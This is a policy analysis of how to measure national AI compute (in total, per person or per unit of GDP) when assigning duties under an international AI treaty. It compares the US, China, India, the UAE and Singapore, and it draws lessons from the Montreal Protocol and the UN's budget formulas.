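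The ranking can depend on that assumption. Tellan has 8 times Orria's income per person and 20 times its compute per person. If b is 1, Tellan's predicted compute per person is 8 times Orria's, so its ratio of actual to predicted compute is 2.5 times Orria's. If b is 1.5, Tellan's predicted compute per person is about 23 times Orria's, and Tellan ranks below Orria. The order reverses when b is about 1.44. Economists could estimate b from data, but their estimate would depend on the year, which countries they included and how they treated countries with no AI chips.

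A fitted curve would also make each country's duties depend on what other countries build. If several rich countries closed large data centres, the compute expected at Tellan's income would fall, and Tellan would be further above that level even if it had added no chips.

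## Ranking the United States, China, India, the UAE and Singapore

The United States has far more AI compute than any other country on every serious estimate. China, India, the UAE and Singapore are harder to rank, because their positions depend on whether compute is measured in total, per person or per unit of GDP, and because good estimates exist for only some of them. When Epoch AI announced its trade database, it gave shares only for the United States and China. For the UAE and Singapore, it is more useful to calculate the share of world compute each would need to tie with another country.

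The calculations below use rounded populations and GDPs for 2025–26, with GDP at market exchange rates. The UAE has about 11 million people and a GDP of $570 billion, and Singapore has 6.1 million people and a GDP of $600 billion. An error of 5% in any of these figures would change a ratio by about 5%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the compute estimates.

### The United States, China and India

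The table multiplies each country's share of AI compute by a world stock of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, the figure in Stanford HAI's 2026 report. The stock has since grown, but a larger total would raise the last three rows in proportion and leave the ratios between countries unchanged.

| | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute | 72% | about 10% | 1.6% (uncertain) |
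| Population | 342 million | 1.41 billion | 1.46 billion |
| GDP | $31 trillion | $19.5 trillion | $4.2 trillion |
| H100-equivalents | 12.3 million | 1.7 million | 270,000 |
| Per million people | 36,000 | 1,200 | 190 |
| Per billion dollars of GDP | 400 | 88 | 65 |

With these inputs, the United States still has 45 times as much AI compute as India in total, about 190 times as much per person and about 6 times as much per unit of GDP. It has 7 times as much as China in total, 30 times as much per person and 4.5 times as much per unit of GDP.

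China's lead over India depends much more on the choice of measure. The two countries have almost equal populations, so China has about six times as much AI compute as India both in total and per person. But China's economy is 4.6 times as large as India's, so its compute relative to GDP is only about 1.3 times India's.

India's 1.6% is the least well sourced number in the table. It comes from ABP Live's *Explained*, which gives no source for it. The article does credit Epoch AI for the American share of the capacity added in the first half of 2026. The Indian share may also come from Epoch AI's database, which launched the same month the article appeared, but this is a guess.

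India's public computing programme suggests a much lower minimum for the country's compute. In February 2026, the government promised to add 20,000 GPUs to the programme's existing 38,000 within weeks (Press Information Bureau, *India’s AI Moment*, 2026). The programme's head, Abhishek Singh, expected roughly 100,000 by the end of the year (The Indian Express, *India’s GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end*). Some months later, Mint put the number at just over 40,000. If each of these chips equals one H100, they make up about 0.2% of the world stock, and the other six-sevenths of India's reported compute would have to be in private data centres. If India had only the programme's chips, the United States would have about 300 times as much compute in total, 1,300 times as much per person and 40 times as much per unit of GDP.

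Electricity offers a second check, but it first requires estimating how much power the world's AI chips use. They needed just over 10 GW in January 2026, according to The Decoder. If computing power grew 2.6-fold during the year, the latest annual rate that Epoch AI reports, and computing per watt improved 1.34-fold, the trend that Pilz and colleagues found, the chips would need about 19 GW by the end of 2026. Xie and colleagues count 13.8 GW of AI data centres in 2024 and project 48.5 GW by 2030, which implies about 21 GW in 2026 if growth is steady.

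If the world total is 20 GW, India's 1.6% is 320 megawatts (MW). India had nearly 1.8 GW of data centres of all kinds by mid-2026, according to figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield cited in Mint, so AI would account for 18% of its capacity. That is believable, since Xie and colleagues expect AI sites to make up 29% of the world's data-centre capacity by 2030. The 1.6% could be right, but it could also be several times too high.

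### Break-even shares for the UAE and Singapore

Two countries tie per person when their shares of world compute are in the same proportion as their populations. The UAE's break-even share with India is therefore:

India's share × (UAE population / Indian population) = 1.6% × 11 / 1,460 = 0.012%

For the per-GDP measure, GDP takes the place of population: 1.6% × 570 / 4,200 = 0.22%. The same method gives the other ties.

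| Share of world compute needed to tie with | UAE, per person | UAE, per GDP | Singapore, per person | Singapore, per GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.012% | 0.22% | 0.007% | 0.23% |
| China | 0.08% | 0.29% | 0.04% | 0.31% |
| United States | 2.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

If the world has 17.1 million H100-equivalents and India has 1.6% of them, the UAE would need about 2,100 to pass India per person, and Singapore about 1,100. One medium-sized cluster is enough, and both countries almost certainly have that much already. They would need even fewer if India's true share is lower.

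The UAE and Singapore would need far more compute to pass India per unit of GDP than per person, because the UAE's income per person is about 18 times India's and Singapore's is 34 times. Each country would need about 40,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as many as India's entire public programme has.

The order of the UAE's two thresholds reverses when it is compared with the United States. Its income per person is about $52,000, well below the American figure of about $91,000, so it would need 1.3% of world compute to match the United States per unit of GDP but 2.3% to match it per person. With a share of 1.8%, the UAE would rank above the United States per unit of GDP and below it per person. Singapore's income per person is close to the American level, so its two thresholds are nearly equal.

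Comparing the UAE with Singapore does not require knowing any other country's share of compute. The UAE needs 1.8 times as much compute as Singapore to match it per person, but slightly less than Singapore to match it per unit of GDP.

### Stargate UAE, running and planned

The UAE's rank depends mainly on Stargate UAE, a planned 1 GW computing cluster inside a 5 GW campus that the UAE and the United States are developing in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building the cluster, Nvidia is supplying the chips, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. On 24 October 2026, Khaleej Times' *How UAE is building AI power through infrastructure, talent* reported that the first 200 MW was due to come online before the end of the year. A count of working chips on that date should therefore have excluded the whole project.

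The next table ranks the UAE against the United States, China and India at each stage. For the UAE, it counts only Stargate and the campus around it, not other data centres. It uses today's populations and GDPs throughout. The first row assumes a world total of 20 GW and uses the shares given earlier for the other three countries. The other two rows use Xie and colleagues' 2030 projections of 35.3 GW for the United States and 2.5 GW for China.

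| Stage | UAE share of world AI power | Rank in total | Rank per person | Rank per GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW, end of 2026 | 1.0% | 4th | 2nd, at 0.4 times the US level | 2nd, at 0.8 times the US level |
| 1 GW, 2030 | 2.1% | 3rd or 4th | 2nd, at 0.9 times the US level | 1st, at 1.5 times the US level |
| 5 GW, 2030 | about 10% | 2nd | 1st, at 4.4 times the US level | 1st, at 7.7 times the US level |

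The first phase alone would put the UAE far above India and China in AI compute per person and per unit of GDP. To match the United States, the UAE would also need other AI sites totalling about 65 MW on the per-GDP measure or about 260 MW on the per-person measure. Existing Emirati data centres might supply the 65 MW.

A 1 GW cluster would have moved the UAE up much further if it had opened in 2026. It would have made up 5% of the world's AI power and given the UAE more than twice as much per person as the United States. By 2030, the same cluster would be only about 2% of the total, because American companies are building so much. Xie and colleagues project 12.1 GW in Texas alone.

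The full campus is more doubtful. That projection, which draws on publicly disclosed plans, ranks the United Kingdom third in 2030 with 1.4 GW, so its figure for the UAE must be lower. Xie and colleagues evidently do not expect most of the 5 GW to be working by then. If it were, the UAE would have twice as much AI power as they project for China.

Two counting choices could affect the UAE's ranking as much as the construction schedule. Dividing by Emirati citizens instead of residents would put the UAE first per person with only 200 MW, at nearly five times the American level. Assigning the cluster to its operators' country instead of its location would credit it to the United States.

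TRG Datacenters' impossible figure for the UAE also appears on Voronoi, a data graphics site. *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?*, in the Croatian magazine Mreža, appears to use the same ranking and concludes that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have few but exceptionally powerful clusters. The Saudi figure is also impossible, because 7 million H100-equivalents from 54,000 chips would make each chip equal to about 130 H100s. South Korea's figure implies about 250 H100s per chip.

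Parties to a treaty who used these numbers would conclude that the UAE had 18 times as much compute per person as the United States. On the estimates above, the UAE would have less than half as much per person as the United States even after the first phase of Stargate opened, unless its other sites were large.

### Singapore and India by data-centre power

Singapore has no single project of this kind, but Khaleej Times puts its total data-centre capacity at more than 1.4 GW. The next table compares this with India's capacity of nearly 1.8 GW.

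| Data centres of all kinds | Singapore | India | Which is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power capacity | 1.4 GW | 1.8 GW | India, 1.3 times |
| Per million people | 230 MW | 1.2 MW | Singapore, 190 times |
| Per billion dollars of GDP | 2.3 MW | 0.43 MW | Singapore, 5 times |

Both totals include data centres that do no AI work. According to the founder of the Indian operator CtrlS, quoted in Mint, older centres supply 5–10 kilowatts to each rack, while racks of AI processors need 100–250. A megawatt of capacity in Singapore may therefore represent a lot of AI compute or none.

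Singapore's lead over India per person is so large that it hardly matters how much of Singapore's capacity is for AI. If 320 MW of India's capacity is for AI, Singapore needs only 1.3 MW of AI capacity to match it per person, a thousandth of Singapore's total. Per unit of GDP, Singapore needs 46 MW (about 3% of its total) to match India and 62 MW (about 4%) to match China. It probably has that much AI capacity, but the total capacity figure is not enough to confirm it.

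Singapore would need about 260 MW of AI capacity to match the United States per person and 280 MW to match it per unit of GDP, each close to a fifth of Singapore's total data-centre capacity. It would need 320 MW to match India in total. Singapore could rank above or below the other country in each of these three comparisons. It cannot be ahead of China in total, because China's 10% corresponds to about 2 GW, more than the capacity of all Singapore's data centres.

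Singapore is also likely to lose ground. It has little land, its climate makes cooling expensive, and data centres already use around 7% of its electricity. The government therefore chooses among new projects partly by their energy efficiency and strategic value. Xie and colleagues project that electricity use by AI data centres will grow 1.58-fold in Singapore and 4.7-fold in the United States between 2024 and 2030. If the two countries had used the same amount per person in 2024, Singapore would use about a third as much per person as the United States by 2030.

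American export policy is another constraint. Companies in Singapore could buy advanced AI chips without a licence until November 2026, when the Trump administration began to require one for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and two other countries, according to Business Standard. This had allowed data centres to multiply in Singapore, and Chinese companies were among their customers. The new rule could slow construction, depending on how many licences Washington grants. The UAE is also subject to American licensing decisions, because the United States extended its chip restrictions to the Middle East in 2023.

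### How secure the rankings are

The United States leads China on all three measures under every estimate of China's compute. Of the four main estimates, the one by Pilz and colleagues is the most favourable to China, and it puts the American share of the world's compute at 75% and China's at 15%. By that estimate, the United States still has 5 times as much compute as China in total, 21 times as much per person and 3 times as much per unit of GDP. If the American share stayed at 72%, China would need 45% of the world's compute to match the United States per unit of GDP, but only 28% would be left for all other countries.

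China's second place in total compute is nearly as secure for now, though its share could rise or fall. The US government approved shipments of almost 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Business Standard. If all of them arrive and each is worth about one H100, they would add roughly 2 percentage points to China's share of a world stock that has grown 2.6-fold since the 17.1 million estimate. But Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

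The order of China and India per unit of GDP is very uncertain. If India has 1.6%, the two countries tie when China has 7.4%. The customs estimate of about 10% puts China ahead, but Epoch AI's count by owner, at just over 5%, would put India ahead. That count leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. If India has only the 0.2% in its public programme, China leads by about nine times. Using purchasing-power GDP would also widen China's lead, because it raises India's GDP more than China's.

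India's low position per person is much more certain. ABP Live reports that Indian data-centre capacity could reach 10 GW by 2030, which is above the Boston Consulting Group's range of 6–8 GW. If India built all 10 GW and used it only for AI, it would have about 7 MW per million people. The first phase of Stargate alone would give the UAE 18 MW per million people, and Singapore would need only 42 MW in total to stay ahead of India.

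India could still overtake China per person by 2030. If China reaches the projected 2.5 GW, India would need 2.6 GW of AI capacity, which is a third or more of the capacity the Boston Consulting Group expects India to have for all purposes. But forecasts for China are especially unreliable. Federal Reserve staff left China out of their chart of planned AI clusters because they had so little information about its projects.

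India's share of world compute could fall even as the country builds more. Rhodium Group expects India's capacity to at least triple in three years, and reports forecasts of a sixfold increase. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that chip sales are growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, the world's stock of compute would grow almost 16-fold in three years.

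Computing per watt also improves, by a factor of about 2.4 over three years on the trend used above. If India's power capacity tripled and the proportion used for AI stayed the same, the country would have about 7 times as much compute, but its share would fall from 1.6% to about 0.7%. A sixfold increase in capacity would leave its share at about 1.5%.

The result is quite different if the new buildings are all for AI. If India's total capacity tripled, its AI capacity would rise from 320 MW to 3.9 GW, and its share of world compute would nearly double, to about 3%. If total capacity grew sixfold, the share would reach about 7%. India would still need about 10% to match the United States per unit of GDP, but 7% would be enough to pass the UAE on that measure if Stargate never grew beyond its first phase.

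Much of this construction may be finished late or not at all. Rhodium Group notes that a typical Indian data centre needs 30 to 40 separate approvals. In the second quarter of 2026, the grid could not carry 11% of the country's solar generation. State governments may also withdraw their incentives, which they offered in return for jobs that data centres are unlikely to provide.

India could not plausibly build enough compute to match the United States per person. With the American share at 72%, India would need 307% of the world's compute. The two could tie only if the American share fell steeply. If their combined share stayed at about 74%, India would have to hold 60% and the United States 14%.

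## Choosing the measure that fits the duty

Once the first phase of Stargate opens, the UAE could rank fourth in total compute and second per person. Negotiators can choose between these rankings based on the purpose of the duty. Letting inspectors into data centres serves a different purpose from paying into a fund, so a measure that suits the first duty may be useless for the second.

### Danger does not shrink with population

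Suppose a developer trains a model that can help terrorists make a biological weapon. The harm depends on the model and who gets hold of it, not on whether the developer's country has five million people or a billion. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) starts from a similar premise, that AI development puts all of humanity at risk, including people in states that do none of it.

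Scher and colleagues argue that the risk from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number. They are responding to plans that would track only new chips, which will soon outnumber the existing ones. If 10,000 hidden chips are enough to train a dangerous model, the risk is the same whether they make up 1% of the world's chips or 0.01%, and however many people live in the country that holds them.

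If a treaty based preventive duties on compute per person, populous countries could build enormous systems without triggering them. The United States has about 12.3 million H100-equivalents and 342 million people. With the same amount per person, India's 1,460 million people would have:

12.3 million × (1,460 / 342) = 52.5 million H100-equivalents

These figures are based on a world total of 17.1 million, so India would need about three times the world's present compute to equal the United States per person.

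Drafters could set the threshold much lower, perhaps at a tenth of the American level, but India could still have more than 5 million H100-equivalents before the duty applied. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so India could have three developers of that size without reaching the threshold.

Very small states would cross the same line with hardly any compute. Tuvalu, a Pacific island country with about 10,000 people, would cross it with 36 H100-equivalents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Summary* (2026), a short guide to the draft treaty, describes 16 as roughly the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. Singapore would cross the line at about 22,000. Inspectors would have good reason to visit a cluster that large, but no reason to worry more about it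 than about 5 million H100-equivalents in India.

Dividing by GDP leads to smaller errors of the same kind. India could match the US in compute per unit of GDP with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, as many as China has now. Its allowance would grow with its economy, although economic growth does not make models safer.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced gigawatt-scale sites totalling 5 GW in India and 5 GW in the UAE. If all these sites were built, the UAE would have more than 130 times as much capacity per person, but inspectors would have a similar amount of hardware to check in each country.

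### Runs, clusters and national totals

A country's total compute is a better guide to danger than either ratio, but still a rough one, because a country could have a large stock of compute and no frontier developer. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's operating supply at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to uses such as recommending videos, running openly available models and serving smaller developers.

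A country with very little compute could also break a strict limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that 1,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, which is the most their draft allows in one training run. Those chips make up 0.006% of the world's compute, so a treaty that exempted every country with less than 1% would exempt clusters up to about 170 times as large.

A ban therefore has to apply to individual training runs, and inspections to individual clusters. National totals are still useful for deciding where to station inspectors and which countries a treaty must include, but they can change quickly. Finke considers the case of a state outside the treaty buying enough chips for a training run at the legal limit. The fastest frontier data centre took around four months to build, so Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving the treaty. Members could then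 withdraw in time to stay ahead of that state.

National totals would matter more if running a model became as dangerous as training one. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the draft by Scher and colleagues, proposes letting people keep running existing models because these are not catastrophically dangerous. If later models were, governments would also have to monitor the small clusters that could run them. A country with more chips could run more copies, so its total compute would measure the threat more directly.

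### Absolute thresholds in treaty proposals

Researchers who propose numerical limits for an AI treaty generally make them absolute. An early proposal, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, treats training compute as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk.

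*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues. Another, from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), is a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a critical size by restricting access to hardware or controlling how it operates. The other two are 2025 proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre. The table converts their limits on hardware speed into H100-equivalents.

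| Proposal | Bans training runs above (operations) | Monitors or licenses runs above (operations) | Bans hardware above (H100-equivalents) | Monitors or licenses hardware above (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | – | 16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |

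None of these limits depends on population or GDP, but the highest ban threshold is a thousand times the lowest, and that difference matters greatly to small states. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents that could reach 10²⁴ operations in 12 days would need 32 years to reach 10²⁷. Under the highest limits, inspectors could concentrate on the few countries with very large clusters, but under the lowest they would have to watch almost every country. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* bases its low limits on uncertainty about how many operations a dangerous model needs.

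Low limits also require more help from governments. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. The cooling equipment for 1,000 looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. Inspectors would need sales records, informants and local police to find clusters that small, so even a country with very little compute could obstruct the treaty by refusing to cooperate.

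Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that applies the same training limits to every party, rich or poor. Each party has 120 days to register its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and must update the register at least every 90 days. The members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would fund the regular budget, so poorer states would pay nothing towards it. Poorer states that join could also expect approval to buy AI chips from other parties, which states outside the treaty could expect to be refused. Scher and colleagues also suggest access to AI infrastructure as a reason to join.

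But poorer states would have little say. Council members could amend the treaty by agreement among themselves, while other parties could only recommend changes. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, including those in third countries. Buying equipment to make AI chips would require the Council's unanimous consent, so a country without a chip industry might find it hard to start one.

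### What per-person emissions were for

Supporters of per-person measures have a good answer to the argument that danger depends only on total compute. Warming also depends only on total emissions, since a tonne of carbon dioxide from Delhi warms the planet as much as a tonne from Houston. Defenders of equal shares accepted this, and divided emissions by population to work out fair shares of the burden of cutting them. If the importance of totals is no objection to measuring emissions per person, it should be no objection to measuring compute that way.

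They can add that rules based only on totals protect whoever built first. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, according to Scher and colleagues. Under their draft, the owners of these models could keep running them, but a country without one could not train its own. The Council could also limit the world's annual production of AI chips to what is needed to replace old ones and expand the supply modestly. If replacements went to whoever owned the old chips, the United States would keep its 72% of the world's compute indefinitely.

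The advantage would be smaller than this suggests, because many of those models are open for anyone to run. Scher and colleagues even count the loss of America's technological lead as a drawback of their draft. But a country with access to open models may still lack chips, and the draft has no rule for sharing out a limited supply of new ones.

The equity argument succeeds when a treaty divides something fixed. If production is capped, a chip that goes to an American company cannot go to an Indian one, so someone has to justify the division. Population is then a serious candidate for the measure, for the same reasons that support equal shares per person of a carbon budget. The equity argument also applies when countries split a fixed bill, since charging one country less means charging another more.

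A cap on each country's total can be especially unfair to a populous one. According to Business Today's *Geopolitics of GPUs*, an export rule that the Biden administration issued in 2025 would in effect have limited India to about 50,000 advanced GPUs. That is 34 per million people, while the same cap would have allowed Singapore about 8,200 per million. The Trump administration rescinded the rule, but the example shows why an Indian negotiator might accept absolute thresholds for inspections and reject an absolute ceiling on India's chips.

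The argument fails for deciding whom to inspect. Emissions in different places are interchangeable, so if India emits another million tonnes and the United States a million fewer, the warming is the same. Dangerous training runs don't offset each other in this way, and ten careful laboratories in Singapore do not make up for one reckless laboratory in India. An exemption from inspection would also do little for ordinary Indians. Burning more coal at least gives them electricity, whereas an uninspected laboratory exposes them to the same danger as everyone else.

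Inspections also cost money, expose trade secrets and let foreigners into sensitive buildings. A government with few chips per person might reasonably object to bearing these burdens for a danger that others created. The other parties could meet that objection without leaving the site unchecked if they paid for the inspections and gave that government a say in how inspectors work.

### Who should pay

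Financing duties need their own measure, because the danger of a country's chips does not determine how much it can afford to contribute. Suppose the United States, China, India, the UAE and Singapore together had to raise $1 billion a year. The table shows four ways to divide the bill, in millions of dollars. Good estimates are lacking for the UAE and Singapore, so the table uses an assumed 1% of the world's compute for each.

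| Basis | United States | China | India | UAE | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 841 | 117 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| GDP | 555 | 349 | 75 | 10 | 11 |
| GDP per person | 352 | 54 | 11 | 201 | 382 |
| GDP × GDP per person | 884 | 85 | 4 | 9 | 19 |

GDP per person is a poor basis by itself because it ignores a country's size. Singapore would pay more than the United States, whose economy is about 50 times as large. GDP per person makes more sense for setting the rate a country pays. In the last row, a country with twice the income per person pays twice the percentage of its GDP. India's bill falls from $75 million to $4 million, and Singapore's rises from $11 million to $19 million. Negotiators who found this too steep could raise the rate more gradually with income.

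Total compute is a suitable basis for dividing the cost of inspections among countries, because those with more chips create more of the work. Charging this way also resembles the principle that polluters should pay. But companies can move chips or rent them abroad, and a country's share of total compute can change substantially in a year. A poor country that hosted a foreign company's data centre would also owe money for machines whose profits went elsewhere, unless it could pass on the charge.

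GDP is more stable, and a government cannot easily reduce it to avoid paying. It suits a fund for poorer countries' access to AI, where the aim is to collect from countries that can afford to pay. A country that grew rich from oil or banking can contribute as easily as one that grew rich from AI.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States would pay 88% of the regular budget and China 12% if they split it in proportion to compute, but 61% and 39% if they split it in proportion to GDP. China would presumably argue for compute, and the United States for GDP.

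### Who should get access

Measures of need are more useful for deciding who should receive help, but people want to share AI for different reasons. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. It identifies three motivations, each of which points to a different measure: inclusive economic growth, technological self-determination and geopolitical aims.

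If the aim is growth, the neediest countries are those with many poor people and little access to useful AI. Compute per person is relevant but can mislead, because a rich country that rents its computing power from abroad would look poor in compute. A fund should also consider income per person and access to electricity and the internet. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development, which they consider promising and low-risk.

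Technological self-determination means countries can influence how AI develops instead of depending on foreign systems. Compute per person is less useful here, because training a given model takes the same number of operations in a small country as in a large one. If a fund gave every country India's present level of 190 H100-equivalents per million people, Tuvalu would get two. Small countries would each need a minimum amount, or several would need to share a machine.

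The geopolitical aims include winning allies and customers, and persuading other states to accept safety rules. A government with these aims would offer the most to countries whose cooperation it needed, even if they were not poor. The UAE has a weak claim based on need but could bargain for access because it can afford to build large data centres. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could also use such offers to coerce weaker ones.

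Benefit sharing can involve resources such as chips and data, access to finished AI systems, or money, including part of AI companies' profits or the taxes on them. Sharing chips is the most likely of these to conflict with preventive duties, since more countries could then train dangerous models. A treaty could reduce this conflict by offering time on monitored machines instead of the chips themselves. Dennis and colleagues list five possible problems with benefit sharing: it may increase risk, it may involve coercion, markets may spread the benefits anyway, the parties' interests may be too far apart, and leading states may put their own strategic goals first.

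India has a strong claim by most measures of need. According to Mint, it generates nearly 20% of the world's data but has 3% of data-centre capacity. It has about 18% of the world's people, so its capacity per person is about a sixth of the world average. The government is already spending on the problem. ORF Middle East, a think tank, puts the five-year budget of its national AI programme at $1.25 billion, or about 86 cents per person in total.

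A gap in compute per person shows that a country may need help, but closing that gap is a poor goal for a fund. To reach China's level per person, India would need another 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 2025 prices, the chips alone would cost about $47 billion, more than 15 times the $3 billion that António Guterres proposed for all developing countries. A fund would do better to pay for the computing time that students, researchers and public services need.

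### Matching each duty to a measure

The table applies these conclusions to India, the UAE and Singapore, counting chips by host country. The row on a world cap assumes a limit of 50 million H100-equivalents.

| Duty or claim | Fitting measure | Reason | India | UAE | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey a limit on training | Operations in each run | A model is equally dangerous wherever a developer trains it | Same limit as everyone | Same limit as everyone | Same limit as everyone |
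| Register clusters and admit inspectors | H100-equivalents in each cluster | A single cluster can be enough to train a dangerous model | No discount for its large population | Stargate counts from its first phase | No extra duties for its small population |
| Stay within a share of a world cap | Population | Countries have equal claims per person to a fixed total | About 9 million | About 67,000 | About 37,000 |
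| Pay for inspections | Total compute | More chips mean more work for inspectors | Small bill now, larger as it builds | Bill rises with each phase of Stargate | Depends on how much of its capacity is for AI |
| Pay into an access fund | GDP, with a rate that rises with GDP per person | Richer countries can afford more | Large economy, very low rate | Small economy, high rate | Small economy, highest rate of the three |
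| Receive access for development | Income and usable compute per person | Help should go where people lack it | Strong claim | Weak claim | Weak claim |
| Receive access to train its own models | A minimum amount per country or region | A training run needs the same compute in a small country | Can run a national programme | Can pay for its own | Can pay for its own |

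## Turning a ratio into a treaty rule

Once negotiators have chosen a measure for a duty, they still have to set the threshold, choose whose figures to use and decide what happens when a country crosses the threshold. Existing treaties have used per-person thresholds, income formulas and lists of named countries. In 2025, the United States tried giving many countries the same quota of AI chips.

### The ozone treaty's per-person threshold

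The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The UN Environment Programme's *Issues Relating to the Reclassification of Developing Country Parties* (1993) quotes the rule in Article 5 that a developing country could delay its cuts by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main listed substances per person. It could qualify when it joined or at any time until 1 January 1999.

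This threshold allowed populous countries far more in total. India, with about 900 million people at the time, could consume 270,000 tonnes a year and still qualify. Singapore, with about 3.3 million, reached the limit at 1,000 tonnes.

Developing countries below the threshold could also get money from the treaty's Multilateral Fund, while those above it had to contribute. In September 1993, UNEP classed nine developing countries as above the threshold: Bahrain, Brunei, Cyprus, Kuwait, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Together they owed 2.6% of the fund's budget. Singapore had paid nearly four-fifths of its contributions for 1991–93, and the UAE had paid none of the $560,000 it owed.

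Countries above the threshold had to stop using most of the listed substances by January 1996, but doing so would bring their consumption below 0.3 kilograms per person, which would entitle them to the ten-year delay and to money from the fund. The fund's staff estimated that ending consumption in the nine countries would cost about $450 million, plus $186 million to close South Korean production. South Korea told UNEP that it would take the delay and ask for the money.

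UNEP's *Decision VI/5* was a compromise. A reclassified country would stop contributing to the fund and could use what remained of the ten years, but the treaty's members urged it not to ask the fund to pay for its national programmes. Countries could correct their data, but a correction could not change their class for the year in question.

Members had already moved Bahrain and Malta below the threshold in November 1993, while UNEP's *Decision V/4* kept Singapore, the UAE and four others above it. By September 1995, Singapore and South Korea had reported consumption below 0.3 kilograms, according to UNEP's *The reporting of data by the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1995). Lebanon was just over, at 0.31. The UAE had sent no data, so the secretariat used its own estimate and kept the country above the threshold. A later UNEP record shows that the UAE moved below it from 1995, provided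 its figures for that year confirmed the change. The committee that recommended this also wanted the UAE to pay its overdue contribution for 1994.

Singapore and the UAE are now richer than much of Europe, but an American regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Appendix E to Subpart A of Part 82* (2025) still lists both as Article 5 countries. The treaty has no income test that would remove them. According to UNEP's *Decision IV/7*, members chose to judge applications for developing-country status one by one instead of adopting criteria. Slovenia, Malta, Cyprus, Romania and Croatia each asked to leave the category, according to the decisions listed in UNEP's *Definitions and classification*.

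The ozone treaty could let some countries delay their limits without much risk. The atmospheric scientist Michael Prather calculated that if all nine countries took the delay, they would account for at most 0.78% of the chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere in 2005. A similar delay for a limit on AI training would be much riskier, because a single cluster in an exempt country could train a dangerous model. Drafters could more safely use a per-person threshold to decide when a country starts paying into a fund.

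### The UN's income formula

The UN divides its regular budget mainly by national income. UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets the shares for 2025–27, using average incomes over three and six years. Countries whose income per person is below the world average get a discount:

discount = 80% × (1 − country's income per person ÷ world average)

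If income per person is about $2,900 in India and $14,000 worldwide, India's discount is 63%, so the formula counts only about $1.5 trillion of its $4.2 trillion economy. The UAE and Singapore get no discount. The real calculation also allows for debt and uses incomes from earlier years.

No country pays more than 22% or less than 0.001%, and each country in the poorest group pays at most 0.01%. The table shows the resulting shares and the amount per resident if an AI fund raised $1 billion a year from all UN members on the same scale. It also shows the peacekeeping rates from the United Nations' *Implementation of General Assembly resolutions 55/235 and 55/236* (2024).

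| | Regular budget | Cost per resident of a $1 billion fund | Peacekeeping, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | 64 cents | 26.158% |
| China | 20.004% | 14 cents | 23.785% |
| India | 1.106% | 0.8 cents | 0.221% |
| UAE | 0.574% | 52 cents | 0.531% |
| Singapore | 0.479% | 79 cents | 0.443% |

India's economy is seven times the size of Singapore's, but India pays only 2.3 times as much towards the UN's regular budget and half as much towards peacekeeping. The peacekeeping scale starts from each country's share of the regular budget, then adjusts it according to the country's level. India's level gets an 80% discount. Singapore's level, which also includes the UAE, Brunei, Kuwait and Qatar, gets 7.5%. The five permanent members of the Security Council pay extra to cover the discounts. An AI treaty could copy this surcharge by making the countries with the most compute pay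 for poorer members' discounts.

The maximum and minimum shares also have side effects. The American economy is about 26% of the world's, so the 22% ceiling leaves other countries to make up the difference. Tuvalu pays the minimum of 0.001%, which would be $10,000 of a $1 billion fund. With about 10,000 people, that is roughly a dollar each, more than each Singaporean would pay. A treaty could avoid this by exempting very small states.

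Political bargaining can also override the formula. The Bahamas, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia belong to a UN peacekeeping assessment level with no discount, but they will get a 7.5% discount until the end of 2027, which the permanent members of the Security Council will pay for.

The UN has at least settled which exchange rates to use. It says the committee that prepares the scale used market rates for every country except Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela. If an AI treaty adopted the UN shares unchanged, its members would not have to negotiate exchange rates again.

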